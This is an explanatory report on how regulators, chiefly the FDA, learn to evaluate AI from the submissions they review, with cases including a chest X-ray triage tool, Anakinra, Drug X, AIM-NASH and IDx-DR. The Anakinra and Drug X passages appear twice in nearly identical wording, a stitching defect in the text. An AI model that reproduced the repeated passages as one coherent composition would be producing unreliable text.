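# How regulators learn to evaluate AI systems from the submissions they review

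## What a regulator needs to know to judge an AI system

Government agencies decide whether a new medical device may go on sale, whether an aircraft design is fit to fly and whether a bank controls its risks. A growing share of what they judge contains artificial intelligence (AI), usually a machine-learning model, which is software whose behavior comes from patterns in data rather than, as in older software, from rules an engineer wrote. The agencies rarely had the expertise to judge AI when the first cases arrived. They have since gained much of it from reviewing cases and from trials, workshops and joint projects with the companies involved.

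A submission is the file of evidence a company gives a regulator to obtain a decision or meet a legal duty. A reviewer is the agency employee who assesses it; bank supervisors call the equivalent an examiner. Technical review capacity means the staff, methods, records and tools that let an agency judge technical evidence for itself.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that other aviation authorities ask an applicant what the system is for, what it should not be used for, how the developer chose and labelled the data, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions, and how anyone would notice the system getting worse in service. It also suggests that authorities ask themselves what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and what they can check directly. Recognizing a bad answer to these questions is harder than copying the list.

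### One submission, from filing to decision

A hypothetical company makes software that flags probable collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that a radiologist looks at those images first. To sell it in the United States, the company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through the 510(k) route, which requires it to show that the software is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the predicate.

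The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what the agency would like a company to submit. Guidance is a published and normally non-binding statement of the evidence an agency expects. Under the draft, the company should describe the software's inputs and outputs, its intended users and how it fits into clinical work, and should supply a risk file. It should describe the model in enough detail for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". It should also explain where the training and test data came from and what reference standard it used, meaning the best available truth about each patient (for example, the agreed reading of three radiologists). It should report test results for all patients together and for subgroups.

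The FDA's *510(k) Submission Process* describes how the agency handles a submission. Staff check that the company has paid the fee and that the electronic file is complete, and then a lead reviewer takes over. The reviewer should contact the company within 60 calendar days of the FDA receiving the submission. If the open questions look small, the reviewer and the company settle them without pausing the review, by telephone for example. If they look large, the reviewer sends a formal request for additional information, which puts the submission on hold. The company then has 180 days to answer in full, with no extension.

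In the invented case, the software caught 94% of collapsed lungs in the company's test. The reviewer notices that the test images came from the same two hospitals as the training images, and knows that hospitals often X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A model could score well by detecting signs of the portable machine instead of signs of a collapsed lung. The FDA describes the same problem in its draft, with examples where all the diseased cases come from one instrument or the photographs of melanomas include a ruler. If the test data have the same flaw as the training data, the test is unlikely to reveal it.

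On day 55 the reviewer sends a formal request for the company to report results separately for portable and fixed machines, using images from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. (In its draft, the FDA says at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.) On fixed machines the software catches only 71%. The company retrains the model, tests it on fresh images from three more hospitals, gets about 90% on both kinds of machine and replies after 150 days. The reviewer then checks that the company tested the version it will sell, and that nobody adjusted the model after seeing the new test results. Thirty days later the FDA issues a decision letter finding the software substantially equivalent.

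The question that mattered most came from a fact about hospital practice that appeared nowhere in the file.

### Three legal settings

The FDA could insist on an answer to that question because the company could not sell without one. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation, in which the regulator requires testing and can use the results to block the product. Drug regulation is the fullest example. The FDA follows the clinical trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, though with less precision, then receives a massive dossier and bases its decision on it. Afterwards it can still demand label changes, order further studies or take the drug off the market. But it has the most power over the company before the sale, which is also when it receives most of the evidence.

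Aviation authorities, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and EASA in Europe, certify designs. The FAA's rules for aircraft equipment are performance-based, requiring that a system perform its intended function and not introduce an unacceptable hazard. Industry standards supply methods for working out how critical a part is and how much assurance its design needs. These methods were missing for AI when the FAA wrote its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. Designers therefore had to develop their own methods of proof and coordinate them with the FAA, which allowed for new ideas but left companies unsure what the agency would accept. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act.

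A bank generally needs no permission to start using a model. Examiners supervise the bank as a whole, year after year, and the bank is responsible for its own model risk management, which involves listing, validating and controlling the models it relies on. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the three main US banking agencies issued together in April 2026, centers on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to force a change. Examiners will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but the agencies can still act against unsafe practices that stem from poor control of models. Examiners therefore often assess the bank's own evaluation of a model. But they can follow the bank over time, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that bank regulators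 see hundreds if not thousands of indicators on each institution every quarter.

### Why AI is hard to review

Conventional methods in aviation assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a design. The FAA concedes that such explanations do not readily extend to a system that learned its task. Engineers ordinarily break a broad requirement into smaller ones and trace each to the part that meets it. Training leaves at most a partial trail of this kind, and EASA concludes that an authority cannot separate a model's behavior from the data and the learning process behind it. A reviewer can judge much of ordinary software from its specification and code, but reviewing a trained model requires some ability to judge datasets.

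Performance also varies from place to place. The X-ray software failed on one kind of machine, but it could also have failed on a group of patients or in a country with different medical practice. The FDA warns that when a company reports only overall results, acceptable results in some subgroups can hide poor results in others. Inputs can also change after the sale, for instance when a hospital changes its equipment. This is called data drift, and users may not notice it.

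A regulator also needs to know how a system may change after approval. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps adapting. An adapting system can drift from the safety profile the agency examined. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's view that such systems may need new regulations, with active monitoring or "recurrent certification" as examples. Medical device makers can describe intended changes in what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan and seek authorization for them together with the device, which means the reviewer has to judge versions that do not exist yet.

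Behind all of this lies the developer's better knowledge. The company built the model, ran the experiments that failed and chose which results to write up. In the formal model of approval regulation that Daniel Carpenter, one of the two authors of *An FDA for AI?*, published with Michael Ting in 2007, the company starts with a more precise estimate of the product's quality, but everyone observes every experiment. That is a simplification even for drugs, since a company may hold parts of its trial records that the regulator lacks. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, Carpenter and Ezell sketch several worse situations:

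- The regulator observes the laboratory but only some of its tests.
- It observes every test, and the tests miss an undesirable behavior.
- It examines the original model and never sees a modified one.
- It never sees the laboratory or its models at all.

More disclosure would close some of these gaps but not others. If the tests miss a behavior, the developer may know no more about it than the regulator does, and only better tests will help. In banking, as the Federal Reserve acknowledges, a vendor may keep its model's code, data or method secret from the bank that uses it. The examiner then depends on a bank that itself lacks some of the information.

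An agency that relies on companies for its facts risks information capture, in which a company gains influence by controlling what the regulator knows. But Carpenter and Ezell argue that even a profitable drug company has strong reasons to behave well in front of the regulator, because drug companies earn most from their newest products and will return with another one. A company with a single product has less to lose by withholding facts.

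### Where the learning lodges

After the X-ray case, a reviewer at the agency knows about portable machines. That knowledge may stay in the reviewer's judgment, where it is quick to form and use. But it leaves with the reviewer when they retire, change jobs or move to another kind of device, and it does little good if colleagues don't know whom to ask. The FAA has made building up its workforce's knowledge and experience one of the five areas of work in its roadmap.

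What reviewers learn may also pass into the agency's files and methods, such as a review memo, a line in an internal checklist, a set of test images or a piece of analysis software. These remain when a reviewer resigns, but they are lost if nobody can find or maintain them, and they become less useful as the technology changes. Much of a checklist for software that sorts images will not help with software that writes a report about them. The FDA already had years of experience with earlier AI devices in August 2026, when it asked the public how it should assess generative AI devices before and after sale because they may carry unique risks compared with the earlier ones (FDA, 2026).

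Published rules reach the most people, because companies read them too and can fix faults before they file. The FDA says it based the recommendations in its 2025 draft guidance on current research and its experience reviewing a variety of AI devices. But publication is slow. The draft appeared in January 2025 and was still not final in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA had put the final version on its list of priorities for the coming fiscal year.

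Agencies also withdraw what they have published. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance that had stood since 2011. Replacing guidance does not necessarily lose what an agency has learned, and the banking agencies say they drew on supervisory experience for the new text. But they excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank that wants to know what examiners expect of a chatbot will find little there. An agency can also keep a rule but forget the reason for it. When nobody remembers what problem the rule calling for three hospitals was meant to catch, reviewers begin to count sites without looking at the machines.

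### Faster decisions and better ones

Suppose a second company files similar X-ray software a year later and gets a decision in 120 days, while the first company waited 235. The reviewer may have asked about portable machines in the first week. Or the second company may have heard what happened to the first and tested properly from the start, in which case the industry did some of the learning. It is also possible that the agency hired more staff, or that the reviewer asked fewer questions.

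The pace of review is best judged by calendar time from filing to decision for comparable products, read alongside the number and content of the formal requests. The FDA's goal for a 510(k) is 90 "FDA days", which exclude days the submission spends on hold for additional information. The first company's case took 85 FDA days and so met the goal. This count is a reasonable measure of the agency's workload, but it can leave out most of the time an applicant spends in the process.

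Quality is harder to establish, since a regulator can err by clearing a harmful device or by refusing a good one. Evidence that a cleared device is harmful would come from recalls, injury reports and, best of all, a comparison of its performance in ordinary hospitals with the performance in its file. There is little evidence about refused devices because nobody gets to use them. An agency could also test consistency by giving the same file to two reviewers, though they might agree and both be wrong. Companies often do little follow-up after approval, even when they have promised it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies, or 31%.

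Experience can make an agency faster without making it better, because reviewers learn to look for the faults they have already seen. Carpenter and Ezell note that the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Similarly, a reviewer who has learned to ask about portable X-ray machines will review the next X-ray submission faster, but may approve one in which the radiologists' labels were wrong.

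Anakinra is an arthritis drug that blocks an inflammatory signal. In November 2022 the FDA authorized it for emergency use in some hospitalized COVID-19 patients. The main trial behind the authorization, SAVE-MORE, had enrolled patients with high blood levels of suPAR, a protein associated with worse disease, using a cutoff of 6 nanograms per milliliter. No approved suPAR test was available in the United States, so doctors there had no direct way to tell which of their patients resembled those in the trial.

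*Scoping review of the role of pharmacometrics in model-informed drug development* describes how machine learning supplied a substitute. Elastic net regression, which discards weak predictors, identified the patient characteristics that best predicted a high suPAR level. A neural network was then used to find a cutoff that would catch as many high-suPAR patients as possible, while requiring that at least 95% of the patients selected really had high levels. The rule was built on data from SAVE-MORE and checked on data from another trial, SAVE.

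With the 95% condition, a doctor can be fairly sure that a selected patient resembles the trial's patients, but a rule that strict will usually exclude some people who would have qualified by the blood test.

Applying the finished rule didn't require a computer. A patient met it by having at least three of eight characteristics, including an age of at least 75, current or past smoking, low hemoglobin and a history of ischemic stroke. This made the reviewers' job easier because they could read the eight items and consider whether each made medical sense, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

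Investigators selected patients for the SAVE-MORE trial with a blood test for suPAR, and the rule replaced that test only afterwards, although accounts of the case often describe AI as choosing the trial's patients. The rule could be no better than the trial behind it. *Anakinra authorized to treat severe coronavirus disease 2019* criticizes the authorization, faulting both the trial's design and the idea of treating COVID-19 by suppressing inflammation. Even a rule that identified high-suPAR patients perfectly would not have answered either objection.

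In the other case, which is anonymized, Huang describes a Drug X that failed its phase 2 trial, the mid-sized trial that usually comes before the large confirmatory ones, because patients on placebo improved more than expected. The company suspected that some participants had unusual patterns of symptoms. It trained an isolation forest, an algorithm that scores how easily each person can be separated from everyone else in the data, and proposed excluding easily separated people from both of its phase 3 trials. When the company applied the filter to the phase 2 data, the drug's effect looked larger. Trials of another drug for the same condition showed similar trends, but the filter had been built with data from those same trials, which weakens that check.

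The FDA suggested using the filter, an isolation forest, in only one of the two trials. It was worried that the model was hard to explain and that the results might not carry over to other patients, and it thought at least one trial should include the people the filter would remove. This was a good practical approach because the FDA didn't have to settle whether the model was right. If the drug works only in the filtered trial, the two trials will show that its benefit may depend on the filter.

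## How the FDA's drug reviewers turned submissions, workshops and comments into guidance

The X-ray software in the earlier example was itself the product under review. Drug companies more often use AI to produce evidence about another product. For example, a model may choose which patients enter a trial or measure how far a disease has advanced in a tissue sample. In January 2025 the FDA published its first guidance on such uses, the draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. In its announcement, the FDA said the draft drew on an expert workshop in December 2022, more than 800 comments on two discussion papers from 2023, and experience with more than 500 submissions that had AI components.

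Official accounts of these sources differ slightly. On its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the FDA also credits an October 2025 workshop, held nine months after the draft came out. Ruihao Huang, the agency's AI review lead, puts the number of submissions at over 300 in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Drug Development and Regulation*. The phrase "informed by" is vague, and it takes some research to work out what the FDA learned from each source.

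### What the submission counts cover

Two FDA centers receive most of these submissions. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) reviews most medicines, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) reviews products such as vaccines, blood products and gene therapies. CDER received one submission in 2016 and one in 2017, according to IntuitionLabs' *How Many FDA Submissions Use AI?* (2026), a consultancy's review of the public figures. Hao Zhu, the director of CDER's Division of Pharmacometrics, gave figures of three for 2018 and 170 for 2022, as Eglovitch reported in *FDA sees rapid uptick in drug and biologic submissions with AI/ML components* (2023). The number jumped to 132 in 2021. It had been 14 the year before, according to Citeline's *FDA's CDER Is Fostering Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Drug Development*, which gives 175 rather than 170 for 2022.

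Later figures are running totals since 2016, and they do not all cover the same part of the agency:

- Over 300 at CDER by May 2024, in a talk by a CDER policy official, Fakhouri (2024), in *Responsive Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Drug Development*.
- Over 500 at CDER for the years 2016 to 2023, on the FDA's web page.
- Over 800 at CDER alone by December 2025. Tala Fakhouri gave this figure too, after moving from the FDA to the research contractor Parexel, as Eglovitch reported in *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach* (2025).
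- Over 1,000 at CDER and CBER together by June 2026, from the FDA official Anindita Saha, in a conference report by Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*.

So part of the rise from 800 to 1,000 may come from adding a second center. The CDER totals also suggest that its yearly intake has grown little since 2022. They rose from 500 at the end of 2023 to 800 in December 2025, which is about 150 submissions a year, slightly fewer than in 2022. Officials round the totals and seldom give a cutoff date, so the true yearly figure could be well above 150. Still, most of the rapid growth seems to have happened between 2020 and 2021.

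In a 2022 landscape study, Qi Liu and colleagues at the FDA set the method for the early counts. They searched CDER's databases for submissions containing the words "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence". The search covered investigational new drug applications (INDs), in which a company asks to test a drug in people, and applications to market brand-name, generic and biological drugs.

The study missed submissions in which a company fitted a neural network but used neither search phrase. Huang's list of methods in AI submissions includes LASSO and elastic net, which many statisticians would simply call regression. The study also counted a passing mention of machine learning the same as a model on which the whole application depended. IntuitionLabs raises both possibilities, and nobody outside the FDA can tell which error is larger. The count included uses in drug discovery, which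 the FDA later left out of the guidance.

The type of submission matters more for learning than the number. In 2021, 128 of the submissions were INDs and only 2 were applications to market a drug, according to IntuitionLabs. A reviewer of an IND comments on a plan, and may not find out whether the model worked or the advice was good until the trial ends years later, if the company continues at all. Reviewers have therefore probably learned the outcomes of far fewer than the 500 submissions they read.

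Few people did the specialist part of that reading. *Application of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Drug Development* (Zhu, February 2023) named three AI reviewers in CDER's Office of Clinical Pharmacology. Staff elsewhere in the agency also handled AI, but a group that small can discuss what it learned from one submission and apply it to the next long before anyone writes it into guidance.

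### Anakinra and Drug X

Much of what reviewers saw in these files is confidential, but two cases are at least partly public. Anakinra is an arthritis drug that blocks an inflammatory signal. In November 2022, the FDA authorized it for emergency use in some hospitalized COVID-19 patients. The main trial behind the authorization, SAVE-MORE, had enrolled patients with high blood levels of suPAR, a protein associated with worse disease, using a cutoff of 6 nanograms per milliliter. No approved suPAR test was available in the United States, so doctors there could not directly tell which of their patients resembled those in the trial.

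*Scoping review of the role of pharmacometrics in model-informed drug development* describes how machine learning was used to develop a substitute. Elastic net regression, which discards weak predictors, picked out the patient characteristics that best predicted a high suPAR level. A neural network was then used to find a cutoff that would identify as many high-suPAR patients as possible, while requiring that at least 95% of the patients selected had high levels. The rule was built on data from the SAVE-MORE trial and checked on data from another trial, SAVE.

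With the 95% condition, a doctor can be fairly sure that a selected patient resembles the trial's patients, but a rule that strict will usually exclude some people the blood test would have selected.

People could apply the finished rule without a computer. A patient met it by having at least three of eight characteristics, including an age of at least 75, current or past smoking, low hemoglobin and a history of ischemic stroke. This made the reviewers' job easier because they could ask whether each characteristic made medical sense, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

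The trial chose patients with a blood test, and the rule replaced that test only afterwards, though accounts of the case sometimes say that AI chose the trial's patients. The rule could be no better than the trial behind it. *Anakinra authorized to treat severe coronavirus disease 2019* criticizes both the design of SAVE-MORE and the idea of treating COVID-19 by suppressing inflammation. Both objections would stand even if the rule identified high-suPAR patients perfectly.

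In the other case, which Huang describes without names, a Drug X failed its phase 2 trial, the mid-sized trial that usually comes before the large confirmatory ones, after patients on placebo improved more than expected. To find participants with unusual patterns of symptoms, the company trained an isolation forest, an algorithm that scores how easily each person can be separated from everyone else in the data. The company proposed to exclude the easily separated people from both of its phase 3 trials. When it applied the filter to the old phase 2 data, the drug's effect looked larger. Trials of another drug for the same condition showed similar trends, but the filter had been built with data from those trials, which makes them a weaker check.

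The FDA suggested using the filter in only one of the two trials. It worried that the model would be hard to explain and that the results might not carry over to other patients, and it thought at least one trial should include the people the filter would remove. This was a good practical suggestion because the FDA didn't have to settle whether the isolation forest was right. If the drug works only in the filtered trial, the results will show that its benefit may depend on the filter.

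### The seven steps

In the 2025 draft, the FDA turns this kind of reasoning into a procedure. Its aim is "credibility", meaning trust in a model's performance for one particular context of use, which is the specific role and scope of the model in answering a specific question. A company should:

1. define the question;
2. define the context of use;
3. assess the model risk;
4. plan how to establish credibility;
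5. carry out the plan;
6. report the results and any departures from the plan;
7. decide whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much weight the model's output carries compared with the other evidence on the question, and decision consequence is how bad a wrong answer would be. The FDA uses two hypothetical drugs to show how the ratings combine.

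Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, all participants stayed for 24 hours of inpatient monitoring after a dose, although some turned out to be at low risk. The company now wants to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and lab values, and to send low-risk participants home instead of monitoring them as inpatients. Only the model's prediction would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant sent home by mistake could have the reaction far from help, so the consequence of an error is also high, and together these make the model risk high.

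Drug B is an injectable medicine that comes in multidose vials. A manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images. A wrong fill level could lead to medication errors, so again the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a sample from each batch, so the AI system has low influence and the model risk is medium. If the manufacturer stopped sampling, the same system would become high-risk.

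The risk rating determines how much information the FDA asks for in step 4. It may ask for very little about a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may ask for the model's architecture and inputs, the reasons for choosing them, the origin and labelling of the data, the training method, and results on test data not used in development, such as data from a different trial. It asks for confidence intervals with every performance figure.

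An invented example for Drug A shows why the intervals matter. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 test participants had the reaction and the model rated 18 of them as high-risk. The model caught 90% of the cases, but with only 20 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. At the low end, the model would miss nearly a third of the people who would have the reaction, and they would be sent home.

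If the company or the FDA finds in step 7 that the model isn't credible enough, the company can add other evidence so that the decision no longer rests on the model alone, test the model more rigorously, add development data, put in safeguards, change the modeling approach, or drop that use of the model. For Drug A, having a doctor assess every participant would reduce the model's influence. The FDA's advice on Drug X followed the same logic, but Huang doesn't date that case, so the advice may have come before or after the draft.

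The draft also covers models that stay in use, mainly in manufacturing. The FDA wants companies to keep monitoring how these models perform, and companies may have to repeat parts of the plan if a model changes enough.

The first three steps drew less on the 500 submissions than one might expect. In a footnote, the FDA explains that the high-level concepts there drew on ASME V&V40, an engineering standard for judging computer models of medical devices. The standard was written with physics-based models in mind, such as simulations of the stress on an implant, and the drug reviewers sensibly applied its approach to a different kind of model. They could still have learned from submissions that the borrowed ideas fitted, or used submissions to shape the long list in step 4, but the public record doesn't show which items came from submissions.

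The two examples also stop at step 3. The FDA's reason is that the right evidence depends on details that hypothetical cases cannot capture. That is true, but a company that learns from the draft how to rate its model as high-risk must still work out for itself how well the model has to perform. The draft contains no sample plan and no threshold for Drug A. Reviewers who have read hundreds of submissions presumably have views on this, but a company has to request a meeting to hear them.

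"We heard loud and clear that industry wants practical examples," Saha said in June 2026, as Eglovitch reported. When an audience member asked whether the FDA would publish anything about its 1,000 submissions, Saha said that some of the information is confidential and proprietary, and that the agency was working out how best to share the rest.

The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, and turnover among the FDA's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain, Bilodeau reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026). The final version may appear under another name, since the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" for AI under an executive order. CDER now also plans a document on assuring the quality of AI software in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, Eglovitch reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic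 safety report submissions, and more* (2026). Its subject is close to a gap that Fakhouri had pointed out seven months earlier, in remarks that Eglovitch also reported. An inspector may ask about some uses of AI in running a trial or a factory that never appear in a submission, so reviewers cannot learn about them from submissions.

### Reviewing a tool once

Under the seven steps, a company justifies a model for use in one drug program, and the next company to use the same model may have to justify it again. Qualification avoids this by letting a tool's developer ask the FDA to accept the tool for a stated context of use. If the FDA agrees, any drug company can use the tool in that context without proving its suitability again.

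In December 2025, PathAI's AIM-NASH became the first AI tool the FDA accepted for use in drug trials, nine months after the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted it. It scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a disease formerly abbreviated NASH, in which fat and inflammation damage the liver. Pathologists often disagree about the same biopsy, so a trial may need several of them to reach a reliable score. With AIM-NASH, a single pathologist looks at the slide alongside the AI's scores for fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring, then accepts or rejects them. PathAI trained the model on more than 100,000 annotations from 59 pathologists, who had assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials.

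Biopsy scores may determine whether a drug appears to work, so what the draft calls the decision consequence can be high. The pathologist is there to limit the model's influence, but one who accepts nearly every score gives the model more influence than the written procedure implies. The FDA touches on this in the draft by asking companies to test the human and the AI as a team, not just the model alone.

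Qualification preserves what reviewers have learned in a more useful form than a file in a confidential archive, because the decision is public, specifies the tool and its use, and lets other companies rely on it. But each qualification is narrow. AIM-NASH's doesn't extend to another liver disease or to scoring without a pathologist, and a rival tool needs its own evidence. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA's ISTAND program for novel drug development tools had accepted only eight proposals between 2020 and July 2025, three of them for AI tools.

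### Who spoke and who wrote in

A submission contains what a company needs to say about its own drug. Workshops and public comments can teach an agency what submissions leave out, including what companies are planning and what they find confusing. The FDA sponsored the December 2022 workshop, and the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy convened the experts. In 2023 the FDA published two discussion papers, one on AI in drug manufacturing and one on AI in drug development. In the second, broader paper, the FDA said it wanted a discussion to "help inform the regulatory landscape". Sixty-five organizations and other parties sent over 800 comments on it, according to Fakhouri.

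The FDA then held public workshops with the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI) in August 2024 and October 2025. Duke and the FDA founded CTTI, which is funded by FDA grants and by fees from its members, including drug companies. The slides from the October event, CTTI's *Artificial Intelligence in Drug & Biological Product Development* (2025), list 12 people on the four main panels. Three came from the drug companies Bristol Myers Squibb, Pfizer and AbbVie, and four came from technology firms that sell to drug companies or health agencies (Microsoft, Medable, Saama and Unlearn.AI). The others were an academic, a scientist from a nonprofit research institute, an FDA official, the head of a patient group, and an independent researcher who founded a project for do-it-yourself insulin delivery. FDA staff filled five of the seven moderator seats, and people from Novartis and PhRMA,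 the drug industry's main US trade association, filled the other two.

Some of what these people brought was useful and would be hard to get from a submission. Jessilyn Dunn of Duke pointed out that software updates change the data wearable devices produce. If a trial measures patients' sleep with a wristband, its results could shift because the manufacturer updated the wristband. CTTI's director presented a survey of 302 respondents on 36 clinical development tasks. On average, only 10.7% had fully adopted AI for a given task. The agency would learn little from submissions alone about companies that hadn't started using AI.

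Other contributions were closer to a sales pitch. Jon Walsh, the founder of Unlearn.AI, which makes models for use in clinical trials, described a stage at which drug developers would "just use a model" and interpretability would be "mostly irrelevant". He may turn out to be right, but the FDA kept Drug X's filter out of one trial partly because the model was hard to explain. He also asked regulators to publish case studies, which would help his competitors as much as him.

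At the same workshop, the FDA's Gabriel Innes broke down the comments on the 2025 draft:

| Commenters on the draft | Number |
|---|---|
| Regulated industry, including trade associations | 54 |
| Technology companies | 11 |
| Patient, consumer and other nonprofit groups | 10 |
| Scientists and academics | 8 |
| International organizations | 4 |
| Doctors and hospitals | 2 |
| Legal and regulatory consultants | 2 |
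| Other government bodies and legislators | 2 |
| Private individuals | 2 |
| Unknown | 3 |
| Total | 98 |

Companies and their associations made up about two thirds of the commenters. Their share of the panel speakers, whom organizers choose, was only slightly lower, at seven of 12.

The 98 commenters made 1,455 comments. Almost half were general, and another 472 dealt with the seven steps. Only 27 addressed the section on meeting the FDA early, although the FDA had specifically asked whether its options for contact were sufficient, and Innes urged companies to "come talk to us!" on a slide about step 4. Some of the general comments may also have covered early meetings. The counts show whose problems the reviewers heard about most often, but they don't show how the FDA weighed anyone's views, and one good comment from a hospital statistician could be more useful than fifty requests for clearer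 definitions.

### Information capture

Companies can gain influence over a regulator by supplying too much information, as well as by withholding it. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, described how excess information has this effect in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). She starts from the rules for making binding regulations in the United States, which require an agency to consider the comments it receives. A court may strike down a regulation if the agency ignored an important comment. Companies can send in hundreds of pages of technical detail, and the agency's staff have to work through them all. Patient groups and other small organizations drop out because they cannot afford the experts to keep up. The agency then hears mostly from one side and settles the issues on that side's terms, even if nobody lies or offers anyone a job.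 Companies gain much of this influence before the public sees a proposal, in meetings about what it should contain.

*Seeking Truth for Power* (2004), by Cary Coglianese, Richard Zeckhauser and Edward Parson, had earlier examined how regulators can get the facts they need from companies. A regulator that keeps its distance may stay independent but know very little. It can instead stay close and limit the risks of doing so by cross-checking what different companies tell it and seeking knowledge elsewhere. The FDA has some means of doing both. It sees confidential files from rival companies, and Zhu listed machine-learning research by its own staff, including work on which patients respond to placebo.

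Wagner's account fits the FDA's guidance only in part. Guidance is not binding, so the threat of a lawsuit over an unanswered comment is much weaker, and a large agency can manage 1,455 comments. The account does fit the makeup of the commenters and the importance of what happened before the draft. In 2024 Fakhouri listed the main requests in the replies to the 2023 discussion paper, so anyone can look up what became of them.

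| Request in 2023 | What the FDA did |
|---|---|
| Say which uses fall under FDA oversight | The draft leaves out drug discovery and uses that only make a company's work more efficient |
| Explain how a risk-based approach would work | The draft rates risk by model influence and decision consequence |
| Say how much documentation "transparency" requires | The draft has a long list, scaled to risk, without thresholds |
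| Harmonize internationally and align with device rules | The draft borrows from a device standard; joint principles with the EMA followed in January 2026 |
| Build partnerships to share machine-readable data | The seven steps contain nothing comparable |

Four of the five requests got at least a partial answer. They seem to have mostly influenced which questions the FDA answered. Anyone who had to use the guidance would want to know what it covers, and a patient group could have asked that too. Leaving out drug discovery is the clearest case of the FDA narrowing its reach, since the 2023 paper covered everything from discovery to monitoring after sale, according to IntuitionLabs. Companies will have welcomed the omission, but it also makes sense regardless of their interests, because a molecule that AI picked badly still has to get through safety studies and trials before anyone can sell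 it.

The FDA (2026) announced ten principles with the EMA after several months of joint work. *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026) lists the same phases as the draft, from nonclinical studies to manufacturing, so it still excludes discovery. The principles cover matters such as data governance and human-centric design, and meet the request for harmonization in a general way. They did not satisfy the request for practical examples, which Saha was still acknowledging five months later. If industry had been steering the guidance, it would presumably have got its examples by then, although their absence is partly due to companies' own claims to secrecy.

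The final guidance will allow a sharper test, because anyone will be able to compare it with PhRMA's response to the draft. That response included PhRMA's own version of the credibility steps, according to IntuitionLabs, and one of the group's directors later moderated the last panel of the October workshop with Innes. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, another trade association, pointed out that drug companies often get their models from outside vendors and may not have the details that step 4 calls for. The FDA will have to deal with this problem regardless of who raises it.

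Comparing successive texts cannot reveal ideas that nobody proposed. Nearly everything in step 4 is a description or test result that the company supplies, and none of the seven steps has the FDA test the model. Drug reviewers have long worked from trials that companies run, so habit is at least as good an explanation for this as industry influence. A reviewer who relies on the seven steps alone will know only what the company reports about the model.

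## How one authorized medical device sets the terms for the next

When the FDA authorizes a medical device, it publishes a summary of the evidence, and the next company with a similar product can use the first device as a benchmark. This makes more of the review public than for drugs, where most of what reviewers learn from a submission stays in a confidential file.

### De Novo and 510(k)

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple devices such as eye charts. Class II devices usually have to meet special controls, which are binding requirements the FDA writes for a specific type of device. Class III is for the riskiest devices, and most of them need premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review. As the FDA explains in its classification orders, a device of a new type automatically starts in class III, even if its risks are modest.

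A company can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to move a new type of device from class III to class I or II. The agency can choose class II only if it knows enough to write special controls that give "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", as a 2026 FDA order on heart-ultrasound software puts it. Companies with later devices of the same type can then take the cheaper 510(k) route and name the first device as their predicate.

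Under the 510(k) test, substantial equivalence, a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Many companies use this flexibility to compare a neural network with an older device that contains no AI.

### The IDx-DR trial

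Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. IDx-DR is software that detects it in photographs without a clinician reading them. An assistant at a primary care clinic takes two photographs of each eye, and the software reports whether it detected "more than mild" disease or that the images are too poor to use. The FDA granted the De Novo request for IDx-DR on April 11, 2018. *IDx-DR*, a page in the consultancy Innolitics' database of FDA records, reproduces the agency's decision summary.

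The company, IDx, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. For part of the trial, it sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar so that enough participants would have serious disease. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and got four hours of training. At the same visit, a professional photographer took more detailed pictures with a different camera. Three readers at a specialist center graded these by majority vote on the established ETDRS severity scale. Neither the photographer nor the readers knew the software's results.

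Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. Both figures exceeded the trial's preset thresholds of 85% and 82.5%.

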